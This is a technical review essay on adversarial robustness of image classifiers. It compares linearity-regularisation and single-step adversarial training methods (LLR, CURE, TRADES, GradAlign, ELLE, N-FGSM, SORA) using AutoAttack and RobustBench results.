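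From the untargeted to the multi-targeted attack, LLR loses 2.1 points here and adversarial training loses 5.5. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to linearity and say it could indicate some gradient obfuscation in ordinary adversarial training. Other results in their table weaken this reading. TRADES, which has no linearity penalty, loses only 1.1 points, and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published loses 1.4, falling from 45.92% to 44.54%. The steep decline is therefore specific to Qin and colleagues' own adversarially trained networks and is not a general property of the method.

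Another reviewer had asked for results with DeepFool, which repeatedly linearises the network and so should work well against a nearly linear loss. The published paper added them in a footnote: 65.87% for LLR, 64.29% for adversarial training, 63.4% for TRADES and 58.73% for CURE. DeepFool was much weaker than the other attacks on all four, so the results show little except that LLR has no special weakness to it.

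The more serious doubt is about the comparison with TRADES. The first reviewer pointed out that well-trained TRADES networks usually have a clean accuracy of 84–85%, whereas Qin and colleagues' versions had 87–88%. This suggests that their penalty weight was too low for the best robustness. Qin and colleagues promised to publish the full parameter sweeps, and the reviewer voted to accept the paper but remained sceptical of the comparison.

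A footnote in the paper supports the reviewer. Under the same multi-targeted attack, the original TRADES network had 52.58% accuracy, two points more than Qin and colleagues' version and only 0.23 points less than LLR. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so the 0.23-point difference could easily be due to chance. The architectures also differ, as the original TRADES network is a Wide-ResNet-34-10, for which there is no LLR result. LLR does have 1.4 points more clean accuracy. The paper's abstract fairly claims only to match the state of the art on CIFAR-10.

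### ImageNet: a clear lead at 4/255 and none at 16/255

The case for LLR is stronger on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues used it to train a 152-layer residual network and compared the results with those of adversarial training and of a denoising network, which adds layers that filter noise from the internal features.

| Training | Inner steps | Clean | Untargeted attack | Random-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
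| LLR, 4/255 | 2 | 72.70% | 47.00% | 0.40% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 30 | 69.20% | 39.70% | 0.50% |
| Denoising network, 4/255 | 30 | 69.70% | 38.90% | 0.40% |
| LLR, 16/255 | 10 | 51.20% | 6.10% | 43.80% |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 30 | 64.10% | 6.30% | 40.00% |
| Denoising network, 16/255 | 30 | 66.80% | 7.50% | 38.00% |

To save computation, they tested only the first 1,000 images. If these count as a random sample, an accuracy of 47.0% has a standard error of

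$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points},$$

and the figure for 39.7% is nearly the same. The lead of 7.3 points then has a standard error of about 2.2 and a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.6. This treats the two results as independent. Both networks faced the same images, which probably makes the true uncertainty smaller. Chance in the choice of images is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lead, although it could be a good deal smaller or larger than 7 points. The random-targeted attack cannot separate the methods at this radius, because it succeeded on only four or five images for each network.

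The LLR figure of 47.0% on ImageNet would probably fall under a targeted attack, because untargeted attacks tend to overestimate robustness on that dataset. Qin and colleagues left out the multi-targeted attack because it has to go through 1,000 labels, which they estimated would take up to several days even on 50 GPUs. On another adversarially trained ImageNet network, Croce and Hein measured 32.0% accuracy under an untargeted attack and 27.7% under a targeted version of it. It is unknown whether LLR's lead over adversarial training would shrink or grow, and no independent test of the LLR ImageNet network seems to exist.

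At 16/255, LLR is two images behind adversarial training under attack and 12.9 points behind in clean accuracy. The gap in clean accuracy is far beyond sampling error. Qin and colleagues suggest that this radius is too large to be a sensible test, since the perturbations are plainly visible and can change what the picture shows. In one picture of a bobsled, the attack removed the kerb beside the sled and added faint objects to the white background. The large radius may explain why every method does badly, but it does not explain why LLR has much lower clean accuracy than adversarial training without being more robust.

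### What the fivefold speed-up compares

On ImageNet, the LLR network for 4/255 perturbations trained in 7 hours and the adversarially trained network in 36 hours, both on 128 TPUv3 cores. The paper gives no other training times, although its conclusion does not limit the fivefold speed-up to ImageNet.

Nearly all of the speed-up comes from LLR using 2 inner steps where adversarial training uses 30. With 4 steps, adversarial training would take about 10 passes through the network per update, one fewer than LLR with 2. On CIFAR-10, 4 steps were enough for adversarial training to avoid collapse. If the same were true on ImageNet, the speed-up would disappear. Qin and colleagues say that effective adversarial training on ImageNet often needs many steps, but they report no adversarial training run on it with fewer than 30.

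By the same count, the speedup would be smaller for the other LLR networks. With 10 inner steps, the number used at 16/255, LLR would be a little over twice as fast as 30-step adversarial training. The 40-layer CIFAR-10 network used 15 steps and would take about 37 passes, more than adversarial training with 16 steps.

CURE also saves time by fine-tuning an existing network instead of training from scratch, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no training times.

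### Hidden gradients or real robustness?

A linearity penalty is meant to prevent gradient obfuscation, so Qin and colleagues also tested it with only one or two inner steps in training, where obfuscation is most likely. They removed the gradient term and penalised only the linearity error.

| Training on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1 step | 88.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
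| Adversarial, 2 steps | 76.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LLR, 1 step | 93.03% | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| LLR, 2 steps | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |

LLR with two steps comes within seven points of its fully tuned version on this architecture. The perturbations that fool the adversarially trained network resemble random noise, unlike those that fool the LLR network. This resemblance is often a sign of an obfuscated gradient.

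The LLR network trained with a one-step search misclassifies over 98% of test images under attack, even though its loss surface is smooth around the test image that Qin and colleagues plot. One- and two-step adversarial training leave jagged surfaces around the same image. The LLR network's clean accuracy of 93% is close to that of an ordinary network, so the penalty probably had little effect. A one-step search tests the linearity of the loss at a single point per image, and the loss can be linear there but not elsewhere in the ball.

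The DeepFool reviewer also objected that nobody had verified that preventing gradient obfuscation improves robustness. The one-step network suggests that it may not. A loss surface can have no sharp bends to mislead attacks and still rise steeply enough to change the prediction. The two-step result is good evidence for penalising the linearity error, which requires more than a surface that looks smooth.

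Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE for gradient obfuscation by running PGD for more steps and then using SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Their wide residual network kept 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, 41.1% under both 40 and 100 steps, and 44.5% under SPSA. If the network's gradients had been obfuscated, SPSA should have found perturbations that PGD missed, but it did so for only a few images in a batch of 1,000 test images.

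These checks can detect obfuscation but not an attack that targets the wrong class or maximises the wrong function. CURE's robustness turned out to be overestimated for this reason.

### How AutoAttack works

By 2020 so many defences had failed after publication that Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning by the user. It combines four attacks, and the network fails on an image if any of them succeeds.

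Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ to explore the ball. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point found so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy. The other climbs a targeted form of the difference-of-logits ratio,

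$$-\frac{f_y - \max_{i \neq y} f_i}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot flatten it simply by being very confident. The targeted form replaces the strongest rival with each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

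The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It changes the image at random and uses only the network's outputs to decide which changes to keep. It is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein include it because the other three can all fail when a defence damages the gradient. On one CIFAR-10 defence whose reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%, FAB found no adversarial examples, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four together reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four on most of the MNIST networks.

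Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. It lowered the published accuracy of 48, by more than 10 points in 13 cases.

### LLR and CURE under AutoAttack

LLR was the exception. The table compares it with the two published CURE networks and the networks released for TRADES and for the original adversarial training.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
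|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CURE, wide network | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.97% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 34.08% | 43.46% | 33.70% |

Under AutoAttack, the LLR network classified 52.84% of images correctly, three more out of 10,000 than Qin and colleagues had measured with their multi-targeted attack. Croce and Hein attribute this to how much computation the original attack used. It took 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack takes at most about 1,900, plus 5,000 queries for Square Attack.

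CURE's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on the wide network and 2.6 on ResNet-18. On both networks, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy objective did slightly worse than the original 20 steps of PGD, so better optimisation of that objective would not have revealed the drop. On the wide network, an untargeted attack on the logit ratio lowered accuracy to 40.29%, and targeting each class in turn lowered it to 38.50%. The original evaluation had therefore maximised the wrong objective and missed some of the classes worth targeting.

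The table also gives fairly good evidence that neither method hides its gradient. Square Attack was far weaker than the gradient attacks on all three networks. After targeted Auto-PGD had finished, the other attacks together fooled one more image for LLR and none for CURE. These results are expected when gradients are informative. However, Popovic and colleagues showed with noisy defences that passing such checks does not prove a defence is sound.

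Independent results do not support Qin and colleagues' further hypothesis that an LLR network needs no elaborate evaluation because a weak attack does nearly as well as a strong one on an almost linear loss. The cross-entropy attack overestimates LLR's accuracy by 2.9 points, and that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network by 0.7. Aiming the logit-ratio attack at specific classes lowers LLR's accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the adversarially trained network and 0.9 for TRADES. LLR's drop is much smaller than the 11 or 12 points that several other defences lose on this comparison, but LLR is no easier to evaluate than ordinary adversarial training. Its loss may not be very close to linear on the images where strong attacks succeed.

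TRADES and LLR again perform about equally, this time with TRADES ahead by 0.24 points. Croce and Hein tested TRADES at a radius of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. A wider adversarially trained network from 2020, a Wide-ResNet-34-20, kept 53.42% accuracy.

Training recipes explain a large part of the differences between published results. When Qin and colleagues retrained CURE, their version kept 45.51% accuracy under their multi-targeted attack, seven points more than the 38.5% that the original wide network kept under AutoAttack. They attribute the gains of their retrained baselines largely to the learning-rate schedule. They also used softplus, and training from scratch may have helped. The 38.5% is therefore a fair measure of the network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released, but it probably underestimates what a curvature penalty can achieve. On SVHN, with a radius of 12/255 and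 10 steps of PGD, their ResNet-18 kept 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Croce and Hein's tables don't include AutoAttack results for that network.

### The best results in 2025 and 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. To keep the results reliable, they accept only networks that have generally non-zero gradients with respect to the input, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop when making a prediction. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and rank each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. RobustBench therefore lists LLR at the original paper's 52.81% rather than AutoAttack's 52.84%.

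In May 2026 the top entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 was a Wide-ResNet-94-16, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the features of an already robust network, was second at 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, but uses only AutoAttack results. The leaderboard's lower figure for MeanSparse most likely comes from an attack adapted to the defence. If so, AutoAttack overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about two points.

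These networks still use adversarial training. The main change after 2019 was in the amount and quality of the training data, as RobustBench's entries for two architectures show.

| Training data | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Wide-ResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images only (2020) | | 57.14% |
| Additional images (2020) | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| Images from a diffusion model (2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
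| Images from a better diffusion model (2023) | 67.31% | 70.69% |

A diffusion model is a network that generates new images resembling its training set. For the larger architecture, going from CIFAR-10 images alone to the best generated ones raised accuracy by 13.6 points. Going from the smaller architecture to the larger one with the same kind of data added only about 3 points. Training details also changed between rows, so these gains only approximate the separate effects of data and architecture. LLR used no additional images, so its 52.8% should be compared with the 57.14% in the first row, which comes from a much larger network.

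More data and larger models may not close the remaining gap. According to a summary in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 increases with both but levels off near 90%, partly because some perturbed images no longer show their original class and fool people too. The paper also reports that higher-quality generated images make adversarial training more efficient, while poor ones limit the gains from scaling.

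On ImageNet at 4/255, the best leaderboard entry in May 2026 was a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. The top ten were all large transformers or modern convolutional networks. LLR's 47.0% robust accuracy was measured with a weaker attack on fewer images, so it is unclear where LLR would rank.

Of the methods near the top, the gradient penalty in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* is the most similar to LLR. A Swin-L trained with this penalty scored 53.82%, compared with 59.56% for another group's adversarially trained Swin-L. The gap is slightly narrower for the smaller Swin-B.

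All of these defences reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average drop of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. LLR's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.28%, which is 8.5 points below that of the ordinary Wide-ResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard, so its drop is about average.

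The newest CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 in Bunzel's July 2026 survey date from 2024. This may be because progress slowed or because researchers stopped submitting networks to the leaderboard. None of the leading CIFAR-10 entries appears to combine a linearity penalty with generated images, so it is unclear whether the penalty would still improve the best current training methods.

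## Can a linearity penalty make single-step adversarial training reliable?

Linearity penalties prevent catastrophic overfitting in many settings, but none of those tested so far prevents it on every dataset and network. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the images gives about as much robustness as a penalty does, with less computation, and adversarial training with two PGD steps takes little longer than the fastest penalty.

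### How the collapse happens

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*: FGSM training goes well for some epochs, and then accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255. Accuracy under 10 steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Pan then saved the network every 25 batches and found that the fall took about 75 batches.

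Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weaker attack of three small PGD steps also rose, to 86%, so neither clean accuracy nor the weaker attack would have revealed the collapse. About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The early failures tended to be images on which the correct class scored only slightly higher than the next class.

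The collapse is possible because FGSM training computes the loss at a single perturbed point per image. Let $t$ be the distance that each pixel moves in the FGSM direction, let $s = \|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$ be the slope in that direction, and suppose the loss bends downwards with curvature $c$:

$$\ell(x) + st - \tfrac{1}{2}ct^2 .$$

Training is supposed to reduce the loss at $t = \varepsilon$ by reducing $s$, but raising $c$ also reduces it. Once $c\varepsilon$ exceeds $2s$, the loss is lower at the FGSM point than at the clean image, so the attack makes the image easier to classify. The loss then peaks less than halfway to the edge of the ball, at a point that FGSM training does not evaluate.

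Collapsed networks show this pattern. Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 at a radius of 8/255 and attacked it at several others.

| Training | Attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| PGD, 10 steps | FGSM | 70.87% | 64.14% | 50.86% | 40.66% | 31.47% |
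| PGD, 10 steps | PGD | 70.50% | 63.10% | 45.94% | 30.32% | 16.96% |

In the collapsed network, the shortest FGSM step lowers accuracy the most. Plots of the loss on three datasets all show a bump close to the clean image and a flatter region beyond it. In the network trained with PGD, accuracy falls steadily as the radius grows, and FGSM is nearly as strong as PGD at small radii.

The 91.33% figure is higher than these FGSM-trained networks' average clean accuracy of 83.80%, so the perturbation must be helping them. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the perturbation can carry information about the label, and a network can lower its training loss by using that information.

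Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked the linearity error during training. It jumped just as FGSM training collapsed, but stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, which uses a multi-step attack. Once some FGSM examples have a lower loss than the clean images, training on them tends to distort the loss surface further, so the problem can keep getting worse.

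### GradAlign and ELLE

Wong and colleagues' remedy, now called FGSM-RS, starts the attack from uniform random noise of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, takes a step of $1.25\varepsilon$, and clips the result to the $\varepsilon$-ball. This often delays or prevents the collapse, but not reliably. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, training with FGSM-RS gave 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18 and 0.00% with a 28-layer wide residual network.

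GradAlign adds a penalty to FGSM-RS. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) proposed it in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. It measures the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ball:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\, \nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d .$$

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Its recommended weight on CIFAR-10 is 0.2. The penalty contains gradients, so updating the network's parameters requires double backpropagation.

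GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction but not its length, so it allows some losses that are far from linear. In logistic regression, the gradient always lies along the weights, so the GradAlign penalty is zero even in the earlier two-class example, where the linearity error was 4.93. This curvature does not weaken a one-step attack, because FGSM is exact on such a model. But because GradAlign ignores the gradient's length, a small penalty does not bound the worst-case loss.

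ELLE, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ from the ball and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It then compares the loss at the intermediate point $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$ with the value on a straight line between the other two losses:

$$\big|\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big|^2 .$$

This takes three forward passes and no double backpropagation. Suppose $\ell(x_a) = 0.30$, $\ell(x_b) = 0.50$ and $\alpha = 0.25$. If the loss were linear between the two points, it would be $0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.35$ at $x_c$. If it is 0.37 instead, the gap is 0.02 and its square is 0.0004. Teymourian and colleagues used a weight of 1,000, so the penalty adds 0.4 to the training loss. If the loss at $x_c$ were 0.95, the gap would be 0.60 and the penalty would add 360.

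Such a large weight makes sense because random points are a poor place to look for curvature. For a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$, the gap is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big|(x_a-x_b)^\top H\,(x_a-x_b)\big| .$$

In the extreme case where the loss curves in only one direction and FGSM points exactly along it, the linearity error at the FGSM point for a CIFAR-10 image is about 28,000 times the average ELLE gap. This is because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one. GradAlign has the same weakness, since its second point is also random. However, when Teymourian and colleagues followed FGSM training through a collapse, gradients changed sharply along random directions as well as along the attack. Random points can therefore be used to detect a collapse, but they may miss milder curvature along the attack.

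### A penalty on the linearity error itself

Li and Yu's method, Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training (SEAT), penalises nearly the same quantity as LLR:

$$\lambda\left|\max_{\delta \in B(\varepsilon)} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\right|, \qquad \lambda = 0.5 .$$

SEAT replaces the maximisation with a single step from a random start. This step is designed to increase both the penalty and the lead of the strongest wrong class, and the network then trains on the perturbed image. LLR trains on the clean image instead, and with a one-step search it kept only 1.6% accuracy under attack. One step may be enough for SEAT because it computes the classification loss at the perturbed image. A second version, SEAT-FL, also limits overfitting by stopping the training loss from falling below a chosen level.

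The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a PreActResNet-18. The PGD attack takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3 | 80 |
| FGSM-RS | 78.0% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 1.3 | 30 |
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 | 30 |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 | 30 |
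| SEAT-FL | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 1.5 | 30 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 5.4 | 100 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 | 100 |

The abstract reports 51% accuracy under PGD, but accuracy falls to 45.8% under AutoAttack. Without the floor on the training loss, SEAT leads GradAlign by 2.8 points under PGD but only 0.2 under AutoAttack, so its main advantage over GradAlign is speed.

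According to the abstract, SEAT matches 10-step adversarial training with 3% of the computation. SEAT's 30 epochs take 45 minutes and the 100 epochs of TRADES take 22 hours, which gives 3.4%, but part of that saving comes from training for fewer epochs. Per epoch, SEAT takes 11% as long as TRADES. Even that is surprisingly fast, because SEAT's penalty contains an input gradient, and differentiating it should take about as long as it does in GradAlign. Perhaps the code treats the gradient as a constant.

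The theory behind SEAT is weak. Li and Yu derive a bound on the linearity error, but their proof assumes the loss is already linear, because it replaces the true rise in loss with the rise that the linear approximation predicts.

### Noise instead of a penalty

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, has no penalty at all. It adds uniform noise of up to $2\varepsilon$ per pixel, takes an FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$ from there, and does not clip the result back to the ball:

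$$x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)^d .$$

This needs no more passes through the network than FGSM training does.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the partial success of FGSM-RS to its smaller perturbations, which result from clipping part of the step. If the noise and the sign of the gradient are independent, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about $0.89\varepsilon$ for FGSM-RS. The same calculation gives $1.53\varepsilon$ for N-FGSM, so smaller perturbations cannot explain why N-FGSM works. Teymourian and colleagues suggest that variety matters more, because the network cannot lower its loss by bending the loss surface at one predictable distance if the size and direction of the perturbation keep changing.

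Teymourian and colleagues, who developed SORA, compared these methods on the same PreActResNet-18 architecture with a perturbation limit of 8/255. PathMNIST is a set of small medical images with fine textures. Except for clean accuracy, the figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
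| FGSM-RS | 82.61% | 42.48% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 82.40% | 42.49% | 20.67% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 83.74% | 40.63% | 19.70% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78% | 42.30% | 20.72% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37% | 46.15% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, N-FGSM is slightly more robust than either linearity penalty, GradAlign or ELLE, but has lower clean accuracy. The methods differ much more on PathMNIST, where GradAlign and N-FGSM both collapse while ELLE keeps about a third of its predictions under attack. This is the best evidence that a linearity penalty can work when adding noise does not.

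Tuning narrows the difference. With half the usual step size, N-FGSM kept 37.08% accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST, but the same setting lowered its CIFAR-10 result from 48.73% to 39.84%. GradAlign reached at most 8.65% on PathMNIST across five weights. Teymourian and colleagues say that ELLE's good settings for the two datasets do not overlap, but in their results, raising its weight from 1,000 to 4,000 added 2.6 points under PGD on PathMNIST and lost only 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

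ELLE has a more serious problem with larger networks. On the 28-layer wide residual network, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 16.89% and varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-100, even its clean accuracy was only 2.17%. Teymourian and colleagues found that the penalty could reach values around $10^{20}$, which overflowed and made the training run fail. On the same network, GradAlign reached 43.63% on CIFAR-10, but its CIFAR-100 runs averaged 7.74%, so at least some of them collapsed.

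Two-step PGD is more robust than ELLE on all three datasets and has the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It takes three forward and three backward passes per batch, only one backward pass more than ELLE. However, it can also fail, since the networks that Qin and colleagues trained with two steps lost all their robustness.

You and Lee report training times for 100 epochs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again at 8/255. They tested ELLE-A, a variant of ELLE.

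| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% | 43.52% | 0.97 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |

GradAlign took longer than 10-step adversarial training and was less robust, which defeats the purpose of using a single step. The times depend partly on the code. N-FGSM took only slightly longer than ordinary training (0.57 hours), although it needs twice as many passes. You and Lee also saved the best checkpoint of each run, so their results would not show any collapse that came later.

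### Smaller and larger radii

Neither comparison includes GradAlign or ELLE trained at a radius above 8/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE partly for large perturbations and long training runs, where collapse is more common, but the independent results do not test it under those conditions. Teymourian and colleagues tested both penalties on TissueMNIST, another set of small medical images, at a smaller radius of 3/255. With the PreActResNet-18, N-FGSM kept 48.15% accuracy under AutoAttack and ELLE kept 42.67%, while GradAlign averaged 15.51% and varied widely between runs.

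They also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 with PGD at other radii. At 3/255, GradAlign kept 71.61% accuracy, ELLE 71.35% and N-FGSM 69.08%. At 17/255, N-FGSM did best with 14.21%, followed by GradAlign at 10.49% and ELLE at 7.96%. N-FGSM trains on perturbations larger than its nominal radius, which would explain why it does worse on clean images and weak attacks but better on strong ones. Part of the difference between noise and penalties would then come from the effective training radius.

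N-FGSM remained stable when the training radius increased:

| Training radius | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, PGD | SORA, clean | SORA, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | 87.85% | 66.86% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 79.90% | 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 72.18% | 37.32% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 67.66% | 27.12% |

These results are for CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. They show that, at least on this dataset, a single-step method can avoid collapse at twice the usual radius without a linearity penalty.

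### SORA: adjusting the step to the curvature

SORA tolerates curvature and shortens the attack when the loss bends. Let $g$ be the gradient before the attack step, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient after the step. The ratio $r = p^\top g' / \|g\|_1$ shows how much of the slope along the attack remains. SORA sets the next step size to

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-r}\right),$$

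or to $2\varepsilon$ if $r$ is 1 or more. If half the slope remains, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. At a radius of 8/255, the step reaches its maximum of 16/255 once about 68% of the slope remains. Each pixel then moves by a random fraction of $\alpha^*$, so at the maximum setting the average move is $\varepsilon$.

SORA averages the ratio over recent batches and applies the average to the next batch, so it needs no more passes than ordinary single-step training. This relies on the collapse affecting all images in much the same way, because the step size for each batch comes from earlier ones.

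On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its maximum for nearly all of training, so the second-order part of the method had almost no effect, and SORA was close to N-FGSM in design as well as in accuracy. On PathMNIST the step changed constantly. Removing the adjustment lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random choice of step for each pixel lowered it only to 45.35%. Choosing the right step length therefore mattered far more on PathMNIST than randomising it, which fits badly with Teymourian and colleagues' emphasis on variety.

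SORA beats ELLE by 3.2 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, but its clean accuracy is 3.8 points lower. On PathMNIST, its lead of 0.9 points is smaller than the variation between runs, and with SENet-18 ELLE leads, with 39.88% to SORA's 34.76%. SORA's clearer advantages over ELLE are that it trains in about half the time, uses about a third of the memory, and worked on the wide network without retuning. However, N-FGSM did better than SORA on Tiny ImageNet with the wide network, keeping 16.58% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 14.31%.

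### A quadratic bound in the logits

You and Lee use second-order information about a different function. Cross-entropy is a smooth, convex function of the logits, and its Hessian with respect to them never has an eigenvalue above ½. If an attack changes the logits by $\Delta z$, the loss at the perturbed image is therefore at most

$$\ell(x) + \Delta z^\top \nabla_z \ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta z\|_2^2 .$$

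Training minimises this bound instead of the loss at the perturbed image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, so the bound needs no double backpropagation. The bound holds however nonlinear the network is, because $\Delta z$ is the actual change in the logits.

The bound can be loose. In the two-class example, where the correct logit starts 5 ahead and ends 5 behind, the loss at the perturbed image is 5.0, but the bound is 12.6 if the two logits move by equal amounts. The bound also covers only the perturbation that the attack found, so it doesn't protect against a better attack. The table shows You and Lee's results from using the bound throughout training.

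| Training | Clean, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after | Hours, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% → 71.13% | 43.34% → 38.48% | 0.86 → 1.16 |
| GradAlign | 82.93% → 79.75% | 45.75% → 47.33% | 3.02 → 3.27 |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% → 77.60% | 43.52% → 45.51% | 0.97 → 1.21 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% → 80.76% | 45.17% → 47.00% | 0.58 → 0.70 |

The bound adds about two points to ELLE-A, but N-FGSM with the bound is more robust, more accurate on clean images and faster than ELLE-A with it. Switching gradually from the bound to the ordinary loss kept ELLE-A's gain and restored its clean accuracy to 80.96%. FGSM-RS became worse, which You and Lee attribute to its poor training perturbations. The bound therefore seems to improve only methods whose attack already works.

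### Vision transformers

Teymourian and colleagues also trained ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, with all of these methods. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training did not collapse, so the penalties had nothing to prevent and made almost no difference. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.91% for plain FGSM, 21.93% for GradAlign, 22.05% for ELLE, 21.52% for N-FGSM and 21.71% for SORA. The results on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

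Teymourian and colleagues suggest that transformers are less prone to collapse, but their FGSM-trained transformer still collapsed on PathMNIST, classifying 82.40% of images correctly under FGSM and 8.15% under PGD. GradAlign also left a wide gap, with 84.07% under FGSM and 26.66% under PGD. The network trained with ELLE predicted the most common class every time, so it scored 18.64% in every test, including on clean images. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 25.74% and training with two-step PGD reached 43.09%.

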